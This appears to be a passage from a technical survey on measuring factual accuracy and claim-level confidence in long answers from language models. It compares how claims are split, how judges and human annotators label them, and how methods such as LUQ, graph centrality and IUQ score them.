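An answer can contain all the right facts and still be bad. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that separate true-or-false checks can't express order or grouping. For example, if each claim describes one step of a recipe, the recipe could pass every check with its steps in the wrong order.

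### Choices that change the labels

Anyone who labels claims automatically has to decide how large a claim is, where evidence comes from, how to treat missing evidence and what the judge sees. The main systems differ on most of these:

| System | What gets a label | Evidence | Shown to the judge with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Short fact | Wikipedia | Nothing more |
| SAFE | Short fact, rewritten | Google Search | Nothing more |
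| VeriScore | Checkable claim with its details | Google Search | Nothing more |
| DnDScore | Short fact | Wikipedia | The rewritten claim |
| VeriFastScore | Checkable claim | Google Search, by sentence | The whole answer |
| ElementCheck | Sentence | Google Search | The whole sentence |
| TriQua | Core statement and each qualifier | Any collection the user picks | The claim's other parts |
| EAVer | Claim, handled in groups | Memory or a search | The whole answer |

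Splitting an answer into small claims makes errors easier to locate, but it can change the meaning. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) ran several splitters on the same medical answers. FActScore's splitter produced 28.6 claims per answer, while VeriScore's produced 3.9 and returned none for 15% of the answers. One sentence said that a doctor might refer the patient to a specialist if certain tests were rare. FActScore's splitter extracted "The tests are rare" as a claim, although the answer had given it only as a condition.

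Checking facts separately can also miss the connections between them. In an example from Song and colleagues, a text says a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Separate checks of the title and the reputation don't test whether the title strengthened the reputation.

Which true claims count as supported depends on the choice of source. Min and colleagues define a fact as supported relative to a source that users trust. Even within Wikipedia, the label can depend on which article the labeller checks. Their annotators marked a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because his article doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's article does.

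Precision can drop sharply if the search for evidence covers the prompt as a whole instead of each claim. *Beyond Precision* searches this way. On FActScore's biography prompts, none of the six models it tested exceeded 14% precision, while ChatGPT had reached 58% when Min and colleagues' human annotators labelled its claims. The narrower evidence probably explains much of the gap, although the models also differ.

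Drawing evidence from a wider source doesn't always improve the labels. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their medical collection because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas. When Wang and colleagues tested the judge without the second round of searching, replacing ten search snippets with passages from full web pages reduced the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 9%, perhaps because the passages contained irrelevant text.

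Evidence for or against a claim is often missing, and how such claims are labelled can decide the result. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results. Of these, 55% were supported, fewer than 3% were contradicted and the remaining 42% were inconclusive, so "not supported" usually meant that the labellers had not found enough evidence to decide. When the researchers searched further on 15 of the inconclusive claims, they confirmed only one and found weak evidence against another.

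Counting inconclusive claims as wrong gives Tolle's passage a precision of 6/9, or 67%. Leaving them out gives 6/7, or 86%, but limits the test to well-documented facts, where the model probably makes fewer mistakes. ElementCheck can keep them as a separate label, which preserves the most information, but standard AUROC needs two classes, so the researcher still has to merge them with another label or drop them.

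In Wanner and colleagues' comparison, showing the judge more of the surrounding text changed 17% of the labels, nearly all from not supported to supported. Across all their combinations of methods for splitting, rewriting and judging claims, the average score for the same biographies ranged from 33% to 62%.

### Two label sets for the same passage

The labels in the first table came from checking short claims against an encyclopedia. Another researcher might reasonably prefer to check VeriScore's longer claims against web search results. Suppose the search finds everything in the encyclopedia article and also a university page confirming that Tolle studied zoology in Oslo.

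| Longer claim | Label with web search | Labels of the matching short claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tolle was born in Bergen in 1931 | Not supported | Bergen supported, 1931 not supported |
| Tolle studied zoology in Oslo | Supported | Both not supported |
| Tolle joined a government laboratory in 1958 | Supported | Both supported |
| Tolle tracked herring migration there | Supported | Supported |
| Tolle published a book about herring migration in 1967 | Supported | Both supported |

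Precision rises from 67% to 80%, and three of the nine details change labels. Her birthplace is now part of an unsupported claim, while her subject and place of study are now supported. The judge made no mistake in either case, given the claims and evidence it had.

Suppose the model that wrote the biography assigns a confidence of 0.95 to both details of Tolle's studies, 0.7 to her birthplace, 0.5 to her birth year and 0.8 to everything else. With the short claims, all six supported claims rank above the birth year but below the two claims about her studies, so the AUROC is 6/18, or 0.33, which is worse than chance. With the longer claims, only the birth claim is unsupported. It ranks below the other four whether we use the lower of its two confidences or their average, so the AUROC is 1.

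## How is a confidence score attached to each claim, and which methods score best?

The confidence scores for Tolle's biography were invented, but a real method has to compute one for every claim. Rewriting the text into claims that are easy to check makes this harder, because the token probabilities apply to the original words in their original order. For example, the model generated "and studied zoology in Oslo", and a later step turned those words into the claim "Ingrid Tolle studied in Oslo". Each token's probability also depends on all the text before it. After "born in Bergen" and "studied zoology in", a Norwegian city is likely even if the model has no information about Tolle.

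Most methods compare each claim with other answers from the same model or question the model about it. A few trace the claim back to the tokens it came from.

### Checking the claim against other answers

If a model knows Tolle's birth year, it should give the same year each time it writes her biography. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, turned this idea into a score for long answers. Their program samples several more answers to the same prompt and passes them to a natural language inference classifier. This is a small model that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$) or does neither. The confidence of a statement $s$ is its average support across the $m$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

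$$\text{conf}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

LUQ scores sentences and measures support as $\eta = p_e/(p_e+p_c)$, which leaves out the "neither" probability. A variant, LUQ-Atomic, does the same for claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, also tried $p_e$ alone and $1-p_c$, the probability that the sample doesn't contradict the claim. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose the claim is "Ingrid Tolle was born in 1931", and the classifier returns these invented values for five samples:

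| What the sample gives as her birth year | $p_e$ | $p_c$ | $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ | $1-p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1931 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1934 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| "The early 1930s" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The same five samples give the claim a confidence of 0.42, 0.67 or 0.79, depending on the scoring method. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last two samples, which neither support nor contradict the year. For the sample that doesn't mention the year, LUQ's ratio divides one tiny number by the sum of two tiny numbers, so the resulting 0.60 means very little.

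Zhang and colleagues left out the "neither" probability because neutral sentences generally don't affect whether an answer is factual. Later results suggest that a claim should score lower when samples neither support nor contradict it. Bouchard and colleagues found that $p_e$ alone ranked claims best for all five models on both of their datasets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeller. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared two simpler ratios, which divide the number of supporting samples either by all samples or by only those that support or contradict the claim. Its labels came from GPT-4o with evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, the first ratio had an AUROC of 0.83 and the second 0.64.

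If samples that don't mention a claim count against it, true details that the model seldom mentions also get lower scores. In the same study, agreement was lowest in the middle of answers. The researchers suggest that models open and close with general remarks, such as that a person is famous, which recur across samples. The specific facts in the middle differ from sample to sample, so agreement partly measures how standard a claim is.

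Classifiers of this kind may also struggle when one of the texts is long. LUQ-Pair, another variant, splits each sample into sentences and keeps only the best match:

$$\text{conf}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s)$$

For the third sample, the classifier would then compare the claim with "Tolle was born in Bergen in 1934" instead of a whole biography. Matching takes more computation because the program has to compare every sentence with every other. Bouchard and colleagues left out a version for claims because it needed about 6,250 comparisons per prompt, versus 250 without matching.

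Zhang and colleagues tested how well LUQ predicts the quality of whole answers, using FActScore labels. Across six models, the correlation between LUQ's uncertainty and the share of supported facts ranged from -0.60 for GPT-4 to -0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. LUQ-Atomic, which scores claims instead of sentences, strengthened the correlation by 0.02 to 0.06. However, ChatGPT split the text into claims for both LUQ-Atomic and the labels, and the researchers warn that this may make the comparison unfair. On 50 Yi-34B answers that people also labeled, the correlation was -0.69 with the human labels and -0.73 with FActScore's. These results show that LUQ can identify bad answers, but not that it can identify the false claims within them.

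### Questioning the model about the claim

A direct question avoids the problem of samples that omit the detail. The long-form version of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. As Bouchard and colleagues describe it, a language model turns each claim into a question that the claim would answer, such as "In what year was Ingrid Tolle born?". The tested model answers it several times, and semantic entropy then works as it does for any short answer. If a share $p_k$ of the answers has meaning $k$, the entropy is

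$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, and five different ones have 1.61. If two answers give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1929, the entropy is 1.05.

Bouchard and colleagues tested this score along with simpler ones that measure how similar the first answer is to the others. All these scores compare the answers with each other, not with the claim. So if the model answers "1934" every time, the false claim that Tolle was born in 1931 gets the highest possible confidence.

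Many claims also don't convert well into questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can also be answered correctly with "comedian" or "writer", so varied answers don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer.

Asking the model about its own claim takes the least compute. *Atomic Calibration* showed the model one claim at a time, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. In another version, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Bouchard and colleagues had the model choose from six phrases, ranging from "no chance" (0%) to "almost certain" (100%). All of these methods need only one short call per claim and no further samples of the biography.

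### Treating claims and answers as a graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, collect the claims from several sampled answers, merge the duplicates, and draw a graph with one node for each answer and one for each claim. A line joins an answer to every claim that it entails. The share of answers connected to a claim is then the same agreement score as before, known in graph theory as degree centrality. Other measures of centrality also take the rest of the graph into account. Closeness centrality, the best of those that Jiang and colleagues tried, is high when a claim is only a few steps from everything else. In the form that Bouchard and colleagues use, with $m$ answers, $n$ claims and $d(s,v)$ for the number of steps from claim $s$ to node $v$, it is

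$$\text{closeness}(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s,v)}$$

Suppose all five sampled biographies call Tolle a marine biologist. The first two give her birth year as 1931, the last two mention her 1967 book, and the first also describes a trip to Iceland and a medal. The birth year and the book each appear in two of the five answers, so both have an agreement of 0.4. But the birth year appears in the same answer as the trip and the medal, so it is two steps from each, while the book is four steps from each. The birth year therefore has a closeness of 13/21, or 0.62, and the book has a closeness of 13/25, or 0.52.

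It isn't obvious why appearing alongside certain other claims should make a claim more likely to be true, and in this example that criterion favours the false claim. Jiang and colleagues say that nobody could tell in advance which kind of centrality would work, so they tested several. On biographies and a second dataset, their method improved on earlier ones by an average of 6.8% in AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve), another measure of ranking. To label the claims, they prompted a language model to check each one against a reference text, and Bouchard and colleagues later adapted that prompt.

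### Tracing the claim back to its tokens

Token probabilities are still usable if a program can match the claim to the words it came from. "Ingrid Tolle studied in Oslo" would map to "studied" and "in Oslo" in the biography. A common score is the perplexity of the matched tokens $A(s)$, which is high when the model found them surprising:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \Bigl(\prod_{t \in A(s)} \frac{1}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Bigr)^{1/|A(s)|}$$

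Perplexity mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Suppose that after "born in Bergen in", the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1931", 0.3 to "1934" and 0.2 to "the", which could begin "the early 1930s". Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, focuses on the tokens that carry meaning and separates alternatives that change the fact from those that only change the phrasing. A simplified version would ignore "the", since it isn't a rival birth year, and give "1931" a confidence of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

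These scores need no extra samples, but they have done poorly on long answers. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) tested three of them on five open models, with GPT-4o labelling the claims against Wikipedia. Claim-conditioned probability was best on biographies, with an average AUROC of 0.65. Perplexity was best on LongFact prompts, but its 0.55 was close to chance. Simple agreement among five samples from the same models reached 0.85 on biographies and 0.73 on LongFact.

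### The most complete comparison

Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these methods, leaving out those that need token probabilities. They used FActScore's 500 biography prompts and a new dataset, FactScore-STEM-Geo, with 400 prompts asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body, and mountains. Each category contains the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote one answer and ten further samples.

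Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each claim or sentence with the Wikipedia article and labelled it yes only if the article directly supported it. The researchers dropped claims that the model classified as subjective, but kept all sentences. GPT-4o relabelled a sample, and its labels matched Gemini's on 89% to 92% of the claims, depending on which model had written them, and on 82% to 85% of the sentences.

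The table gives the AUROC for the best variant of each method, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the number of model calls each method needs in addition to writing the answer, for a typical answer with 25 claims in five sentences.

| Method | Biographies | STEM-Geo | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: entailment by samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Claims: graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | 31 |
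| Claims: questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 176 |
| Claims: self-report | 0.64 | 0.62 | 26 |
| Sentences: entailment by samples | 0.69 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Sentences: best match in samples | 0.64 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Sentences: questions | 0.67 | 0.59 | 65 |
| Sentences: self-report | 0.60 | 0.60 | 5 |

Graph scores ranked first in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but their lead over plain entailment was always less than 0.01, and entailment had the best AUPRC in all ten. Graph scores also require about three times as many model calls, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend entailment as the default. Five samples are usually enough. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

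The scores were less well calibrated than one would expect from how well they ranked claims. The ECE of claim entailment ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, and most other claim scores did no better. PageRank, a centrality measure best known from web search, is an extreme example, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.77 but an ECE between 0.63 and 0.78. PageRank scores add up to one over the graph, so in a graph with about 75 claims each gets a confidence near 0.01, although roughly 70% of the claims are right. Rescaling the scores could correct this.

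Every method except questions had higher AUROCs for claims than for sentences. Questions work better with sentences because a question about a full sentence can have a unique answer, such as the complete list of Katherine Ryan's professions. The AUROCs for claims and sentences are not fully comparable, however, because a single unsupported detail makes a sentence wrong. The labeller accepted only 35% to 53% of the sentences in biographies, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. The two labellers also disagreed more often about sentences, and labelling errors may have lowered the sentence AUROCs.

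Every method in the table did at least as well on biographies as on STEM-Geo. One possible reason is that FActScore's biographies range from famous people to obscure ones, so a score that only detects obscurity predicts many errors, while STEM-Geo has only well-documented subjects. Results for whole answers fit this explanation. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged entailment over each answer's claims, the correlation with the answer's accuracy was 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 on STEM-Geo. One of the question-based scores did better on STEM-Geo, at 0.37 to 0.61, although it ranked individual claims poorly.

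A method with an AUROC near 0.8 can still be useful for editing. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share labelled correct from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 correct ones.

### Why whole answers look better calibrated than their claims

A model's average confidence in an answer can match the answer's accuracy even when its confidence is poorly calibrated for individual claims. Suppose a biography has ten claims. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are true. The other five have a confidence of 0.5, and four of those are true. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the answer as a whole appears perfectly calibrated, but the claim-level expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3 because confidence differs from accuracy by 0.3 in each group.

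*Atomic Calibration* found this pattern in real answers. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on biographies, LongFact and questions about subjects from real chatbot conversations, again with labels from GPT-4o. When Mistral 7B judged the claims in its own biographies as true or false, with the topic given as context, the ECE was 0.25 for single claims and 0.08 for whole answers. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.10 for single claims and 0.06 for whole answers. The paper concludes that models which appear well calibrated over whole answers perform poorly on single claims.

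Part of the gap arises because averaging lets overconfidence in one claim cancel underconfidence in another, which tends to make the whole-answer figure lower for any model. The Brier score favours whole answers even more. A claim is either right or wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7 adds 0.21 to the score on average, whereas the same confidence adds nothing for an answer whose accuracy is 0.7. The comparison is good evidence that calibration on whole answers is a poor guide to calibration on single claims, but weaker evidence that models are especially bad at judging claims.

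Self-ratings can also look calibrated on easy material. On LongFact, where most claims were right, Qwen2 7B's ratings from 0 to 10 had an ECE of 0.04, but their AUROC was 0.63. On biographies, where the model made more mistakes, their ECE was 0.42. A model that rates almost everything highly would produce this pattern.

Self-ratings were better calibrated in larger models. On biographies, their ECE fell from 0.27 for Llama 3 8B to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B, while the ECE of agreement scores stayed at 0.10. Current models may therefore rate their own claims better than the models tested here, the newest of which date from 2025.

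Agreement and self-ratings also make different mistakes, so combining them helps. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.83 and self-ratings alone had 0.71. A weighted average reached 0.84, and a version that shifts the weights when the two scores disagree reached 0.85 and cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.04. The researchers chose the weights on separate labelled data, so this gain requires some labels.

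### Turning scores into decisions

Deleting doubtful claims requires a confidence threshold, usually chosen from labelled examples. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds for 19 methods carry over to new data. The test used short answers, which GPT-4o mini labelled by comparing them with reference answers. For each method, they measured the gap between the share of errors a threshold was meant to catch and the share it caught. When they set the threshold on mathematics problems and applied it to trivia questions, the average gap for Llama 3 8B was 0.07 with semantic entropy and 0.28 with stated confidence. Stated confidence had a gap of 0.17 even when both sets of questions were trivia.

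A prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many of the confidence scores less accurate, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o mini. Bakman and colleagues found that methods for short answers can be adapted to long ones with additional steps but remain less effective on long answers.

Bouchard and colleagues report better results for claims. Using a threshold tuned on biographies for STEM-Geo, or the reverse, lowered the F1 of Llama 4's claim scores by at most 0.03 when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims. F1 here combines the share of accepted claims that are right with the share of right claims that are accepted. But 73% of Llama 4's claims on STEM-Geo were labelled right, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, and the tuned thresholds reached 0.84. A threshold that rejects almost nothing transfers easily, so this test shows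 little about whether a stricter one would.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement estimates how often the model makes a claim, and extra samples only make that estimate more precise. If every sampled biography says Tolle was born in 1931, that claim gets a confidence of 1 even if it is false, because the formula doesn't include his real birth year. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can fail when a model has learned more false than true information about a subject.

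Fan and colleagues show how this happens even when the model is unsure. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, a car designer. One answer described an Irish architect with a firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were wrong. Three of the five samples supported the claim that he was an architect, giving it an agreement of 0.60. Once a model has written "architect", it continues with details that fit an architect, and samples that begin with the same error then support each other.

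Their method, IUQ, questions the model outside the biography, where the false start can't influence it. For each claim $c_i$, the model writes up to three questions $q$ and answers each several times. It then estimates the share $X_q$ of the answers that contradicts the claim or the ones before it. The claim's "faithfulness" is

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X_q$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions. Asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions as 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17. These ratings are rough, since "architect" doesn't contradict the claim at all.

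IUQ also carries doubt forward, so that a false start lowers confidence in the claims after it. The weight of an earlier claim shrinks with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The final score combines $W$ with agreement. The published formula defines uncertainty as the product of the two, so a claim would become more uncertain as more samples support it. This contradicts the paper's explanation that low faithfulness reduces the trust placed in agreement, so the formula is probably misprinted.

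Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on six models with 50 biographies and 50 LongFact prompts, using GPT-4o's labels. IUQ's average AUROC on biographies was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for agreement and 0.84 for closeness centrality. On LongFact it was 0.74, compared with 0.72 and 0.71. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. To test whether false starts explain the improvement, the researchers had the model look for contradictions with the claims after $c_i$ instead of those before it. This should remove the benefit if false starts are the only cause, but about two-fifths of the gain over agreement on biographies remained. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking extra questions of any kind.

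Separate questions expose an error only if the model's answers differ from what it originally wrote. If the model has learned the wrong birth year for Tolle and also gives 1931 when asked directly, IUQ finds no contradiction and the false claim keeps its high confidence.

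## How often are automatic and human labels wrong?

Language models produce nearly all the labels that researchers use to test confidence scores on long answers. Errors can occur when a model splits an answer into claims and when a judge labels each claim. Researchers usually estimate how common these errors are by comparing the labels with human labels, but people mislabel claims too.

### Errors from splitting the text

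Splitting an answer into claims seldom changes its meaning. Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and found only one that misstated its source, although another 13 made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, and most of the others had incomplete splits or unclear references such as "it". After the researchers corrected the faulty splits by hand and scored the claims again, the score changed by an average of 0.07 for the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120.

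Even a faithful splitter affects the score, because it decides how many claims each fact turns into. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, took 6,000 biographies by twelve models and changed only the splitter. FActScore's judge then labelled the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives averages for four of the splitters:

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Supported |
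|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |

Every splitter that prompted a language model gave an average between 33.0% and 35.3%. The parser built claims from the grammar of each sentence and used a language model only to make them fluent. It produced statements such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. Scoring such claims counts the splitter's mistakes against the model that wrote the biography. GPT-4's biographies ranked first for accuracy with every language-model splitter but third with the parser.

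Wanner and colleagues recommend the splitter that produces the most claims supported by the original sentence, which was their own. A later human audit suggests that counting claims this way can also reward repetition. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared four splitters on 25 answers. Three of the researchers judged the claims from 429 sentences without knowing which splitter had produced them. FActScore's splitter covered the sentences about as completely as the best of the others, but its claims almost always overlapped, and some were trivial, such as that a certain date is a date. When claims overlap, one mistake can be counted several times, as would happen if three claims all contained Tolle's wrong birth year.

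The same splitter can also split the same answer differently each time it runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also read 300 of the items it had extracted as claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

### What a single agreement figure can hide

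Many studies check a judge by reporting how often its labels match human ones. This figure can be high even if the judge misses most false claims. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true and that three judges label them as follows:

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
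| Lenient | 873 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 91% | 69% | 0.43 |
| Strict | 792 of 900 | 88 of 100 | 88% | 88% | 0.53 |

The lenient judge has the highest agreement, although it misses 60 of the 100 false claims. The strict judge catches 88 of them but has the lowest agreement. It ranks first on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of true and false claims labelled correctly, and on Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the strict judge also rejects 108 true claims, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. Readers can't tell this from any of the summary figures, so they need separate error rates for true and false claims.

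Magomere and colleagues found an extreme case when they labelled whole answers from Microsoft Copilot. DyDecomp, a method that hardly splits answers, recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Its F1 of 0.68 was still the highest in the comparison.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

In 2023, Min and colleagues reported that their best automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the score from human labels. Both scores are averages, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Of 100 disagreements they examined, they found SAFE right in 76.

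In a more recent study, Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.65. Its errors were mostly claims it had wrongly rejected. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

Those two percentages describe VeriScore's verdicts. Converting them into error rates for supported and unsupported claims requires knowing how many claims VeriScore accepts. In the same study, biographies by Llama 3.1 8B contained 27.6 claims on average, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them (43%). If the audit's percentages hold for these biographies, about 17 of the 27.6 claims (62%) were actually supported. VeriScore would then have rejected about 32% of the supported claims and accepted about 3% of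 the unsupported ones. These estimates are rough because the audit combined answers from several models and its percentages leave out claims on which the two people disagreed.

Missing evidence probably explains many of the wrong rejections. When the researchers checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article, it supported only two-fifths of those that web search had supported.

Planting known errors in a text gives both error rates more directly. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* to check the labels for training a detector that flags invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels by marking such details in finished answers and searching the web for each one. The researchers counted a detail as invented if the search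 results contradicted it or were inconclusive.

Researchers reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in 100 of them. Claude caught 729, or 80.6%. It missed the rest because it never marked the altered words for checking. Every altered detail it did mark got the right label. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details it marked in unaltered text. The researchers warn that these results may be too optimistic, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to check than most of what a model writes.

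A human annotator also labelled 50 details from real answers and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. The sample contained only details that Claude had marked, so it couldn't be used to find any that Claude had missed.

As a final check, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the answers. With its labels instead of Sonnet's, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.92 and another's from 0.93 to 0.94. They conclude that the choice of annotating model matters little. But they don't report how often the two models agreed, and two sets of labels can produce similar AUROCs while differing on many details. Both models also come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

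In some set-ups, judges accept too many claims rather than too few. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim together with the passage that human annotators had used to label it. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of the claims as supported, but 93% when the researchers added the original question and the full answer, even though it was instructed to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. With the added text, all four open models accepted more claims and became much less accurate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost far less accuracy. VeriFastScore and EAVer also show the judge the whole answer, so they are worth testing for the same problem.

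Judges make many mistakes even without this distraction. When given the relevant part of the right web page, the six models correctly labeled 65% to 75% of the claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". All six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5 correctly labeled 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims.

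### Errors in the datasets used to test judges

Researchers test judges on statements that people have already labelled, and some of those labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example is labelled for whether a source document supports a statement.

Four language models labeled the examples and explained their reasoning, so that people didn't have to reread everything. For about 40% of the examples, at least one model's label differed from the human label. Three automatic checks then tested whether the model's reasoning covered the whole statement, whether its conclusion followed and whether each step was justified. The reasoning passed all three checks for 344 examples, and two people examined each of those.

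Besides the 159 ambiguous examples, the examiners found 117 with the wrong label. The model was clearly wrong in only 68, a fifth of the cases. But the examiners' first judgements agreed on just 52% of the examples, so the boundary between mislabelled and ambiguous is uncertain. In one dataset of news summaries, at least 15 of the 47 statements originally marked unsupported turned out to be supported.

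Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the scores of all nine judges in the comparison by 8 to 13 points and changed their ranking. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported statements, with ranks in brackets.

| Judge | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
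| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. It had matched the original labels on the ambiguous examples better than any other judge, scoring 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1. Anyone who chose it over the larger models because of the original ranking was relying partly on labels that reasonable people dispute.

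This method misses a wrong label when all four models make the same mistake as the human annotator. Every correction also moves a label towards a model's verdict, so Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking. The comparison in which SAFE won 76 of 100 disagreements also misses shared mistakes, because nobody re-examined the facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed.

*NewsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in claims from AI-written news reports. An AI judge was less reliable when it called claims false than when it called them supported. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was debatable. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Including the cases where the experts had agreed with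 the judge, about 85% of its "false" labels were right or defensible.

### Human annotators disagree and make mistakes

The experts in *NewsBench* also disagreed with each other about whether claims were true. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, as with kappa.

The rate at which annotators disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. If each claim has one correct label out of two possible labels, one annotator must be wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students agreed on 73% of 200 claims from FActScore's biographies, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. The two people who checked VeriScore agreed on 78%, which gives a minimum of 11%. The real rates are probably higher, because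 two people can also make the same mistake.

GPT-5 nano agreed with the two students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. The study cites this as support for using the model as a judge. The result suggests that the model labels claims about as well as one student, but one student's labels may not be good enough.

People agree much more when somebody else has already found the evidence. Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators relabel 50 claims, using the passage on which each original label was based. Both matched the original on 94% of the claims. This shows that people interpret a passage consistently, but it doesn't test whether the first annotators had found the right passage.

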